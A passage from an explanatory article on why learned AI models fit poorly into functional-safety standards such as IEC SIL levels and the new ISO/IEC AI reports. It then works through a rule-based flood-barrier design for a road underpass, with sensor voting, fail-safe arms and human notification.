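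A SIL covers two kinds of failure (IEC, 2022). Engineers can measure the rate of random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Systematic failures, such as a software bug, occur every time the same conditions arise, and engineers try to prevent them through careful specification, design and review.

Learned models fit badly into safety standards because their errors are systematic and no specification states what the model should do for every input. Engineers can measure the failure rate instead, but this takes a long time. If a system runs for n hours without failing, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour in continuous use, which would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years, to demonstrate. A city with 340 identical junctions could collect those hours in about five weeks,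 but the highest level, SIL 4, would still take about a century. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, and engineers would have to start again if they retrained the model.

According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the supplier Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of the standard's software part recommends against AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. That doesn't rule out AI in a city system if a conventional device provides the protection.

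### What the new AI standards cover

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are trying to fill this gap. Their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) writes that it is still an open question how to verify learned components in safety-critical systems.

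TS 22440, a series that will contain requirements, is in development. Part 1 covers the same three uses and is meant to accompany existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which will give examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry.

Railways are more cautious about AI. A planned amendment to the European railway software standard would acknowledge AI's potential in areas not critical to safety, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*.

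### The underpass, designed in full

South Korea already has barriers like the one in the underpass example, and they also close at 15 cm of water. Asia Business Daily's *6 out of 10 Underground Underpasses Lack Entry Blockage Facilities* reported in 2024 that most underpasses required to have a barrier lacked one. By June 2026, Daejeon had installed barriers at 24 of the 40 underpasses it had chosen (Herald Business' *City targets 40 flood-prone underpasses; 24 completed so far*). The design below goes beyond what those reports describe. Its figures are invented, and it uses only fixed rules.

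An ultrasonic sensor hangs above one lane at the road's lowest point, a radar sensor hangs above the other, and a pressure sensor is in the road between them. *Development of High-Precision Urban Flood-Monitoring Technology for Sustainable Smart Cities* notes that sensors touching the water are prone to errors from rubbish and floating objects, so the design uses only one such sensor in the vote. Vehicles can block both overhead sensors, but this causes false alarms rather than missed floods.

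The pressure sensor also needs a barometer, because air presses on it too. Without one, in a storm that lowers the air pressure by 15 hectopascals, the sensor would read the water level about 15 cm too low and miss a flood that just reaches the threshold.

All three sensors measure water on the road itself. Cincinnati's gate depends on the level of the creek. Parts of Madison Road had flooded while the creek was below the threshold, because water had overflowed the bank upstream.

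The road closes when two of the three sensors read at least 12 cm in three consecutive readings, which takes up to 15 seconds. The threshold is 12 cm instead of 15 cm to allow for sensor error. The lights then turn red. The arms start to fall ten seconds later and take another ten seconds to come down. In the cloudburst, the water rises just over 1 cm in those 35 seconds.

**Disagreement.** A missing reading, or one that jumps by more than 10 cm in five seconds, counts as unknown, never as dry. The controller then becomes more cautious:

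| Working sensors | The road closes when |
|---|---|
| Three | Any two read 12 cm or more |
| Two | Either reads 12 cm or more |
| One | It reads 5 cm or more |
| None for a minute | Immediately |

The stalled van makes the ultrasonic reading jump to 2 metres, so the system relies on the other two sensors and keeps the road open if they both read dry. With only two working sensors, needless closures become more likely, so a technician should repair the third within days.

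If all three sensors appear to work but only one reads 12 cm or more for a minute, the system flashes the warning lights, calls the operator and sends a camera picture. If nobody answers within three minutes, the system closes the road. In the cloudburst, the water could rise from 15 to 23 cm during that wait. A float switch with its own battery therefore drops the arms at 20 cm, whatever the controller does.

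An electromagnet holds each barrier arm up, so the arm falls if the magnet loses power. A backup battery keeps the magnets powered if a transformer fails. In Cincinnati, a transformer failure dropped the arms on a dry road. A switch on each arm detects whether it is down. If it isn't, the lights stay red and the system calls the police.

The barrier arms block only the lanes that lead in, so cars already inside can drive out. The signals beyond each exit turn green so that a queue can't trap them. At 30 km/h, a car needs 12 seconds to travel the length of a 100-metre underpass. Detectors at both ends count cars in and out, and if the two counts don't match after a minute, a loudspeaker tells people to leave on foot and the system calls the fire service.

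During a flood in Busan in 2020, police started turning cars away at about 9.40pm, but many were already inside, and people were hurt or killed at around 10.18pm. The sign at the entrance gave no flood warning, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chronic Flooding Area... No Control or Manual Compliance*. However, an impatient driver can use an open exit lane to get around the arm.

**People.** South Korea now assigns a named manager to each underpass at risk of flooding (Asia Business Daily's *Designated Manager Assigned to 'Flood Risk' Underpass for Supervision*). In this design, the system can close the underpass without anyone's approval, but it calls the manager when the water reaches 5 cm. In the cloudburst, that is three and a half minutes before the water reaches 12 cm. If the manager doesn't answer within three minutes, the system calls a deputy and then the fire service's control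 room, which is staffed all night.

The road reopens only after all three sensors have read below 5 cm for ten minutes and a person has checked the camera. If nobody answers, the road stays closed. The system automatically notifies ambulance dispatchers of every closure so that they can choose another route.

The city could add a learned model that forecasts heavy rain and closes the road before the rain arrives. The model would have no power to keep the road open, so a bad forecast could cause needless closures but could not override the sensors.

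Suppose the sensor vote misses 0.12% of floods, the controller fails 0.1% of the time, and each of the two arms fails to fall 0.5% of the time. The total failure rate is about 1.2%, which is within the range for SIL 1. The arms account for most of it, so adding sensors would barely help. If half of the arm failures come from hidden faults that more frequent tests would catch, those tests would lower the total to about 0.7%, within the range for SIL 2. Technicians should therefore regularly simulate high water at the sensors and check that both arms come down.

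A barrier triggered by a float switch can still fail to protect people when water arrives faster than they can leave. The Osong underpass flooded in 2023 after a temporary embankment on a nearby river collapsed. Asia Business Daily's *An Underpass That Turns into a Horror Space When It Rains* reports that the authorities had planned to install an automatic barrier there that year. If a collapse raised the water by 50 cm a minute, the float switch would release the arms at 20 cm, but the water would be about 28 cm deep by the time they were down, and anyone stuck inside would have very little time to get out. Only closing the road before the water arrived would protect them. A river gauge could trigger that closure, but it would close a dry road whenever the river ran high, and an embankment can also collapse while the river is below the trigger level.
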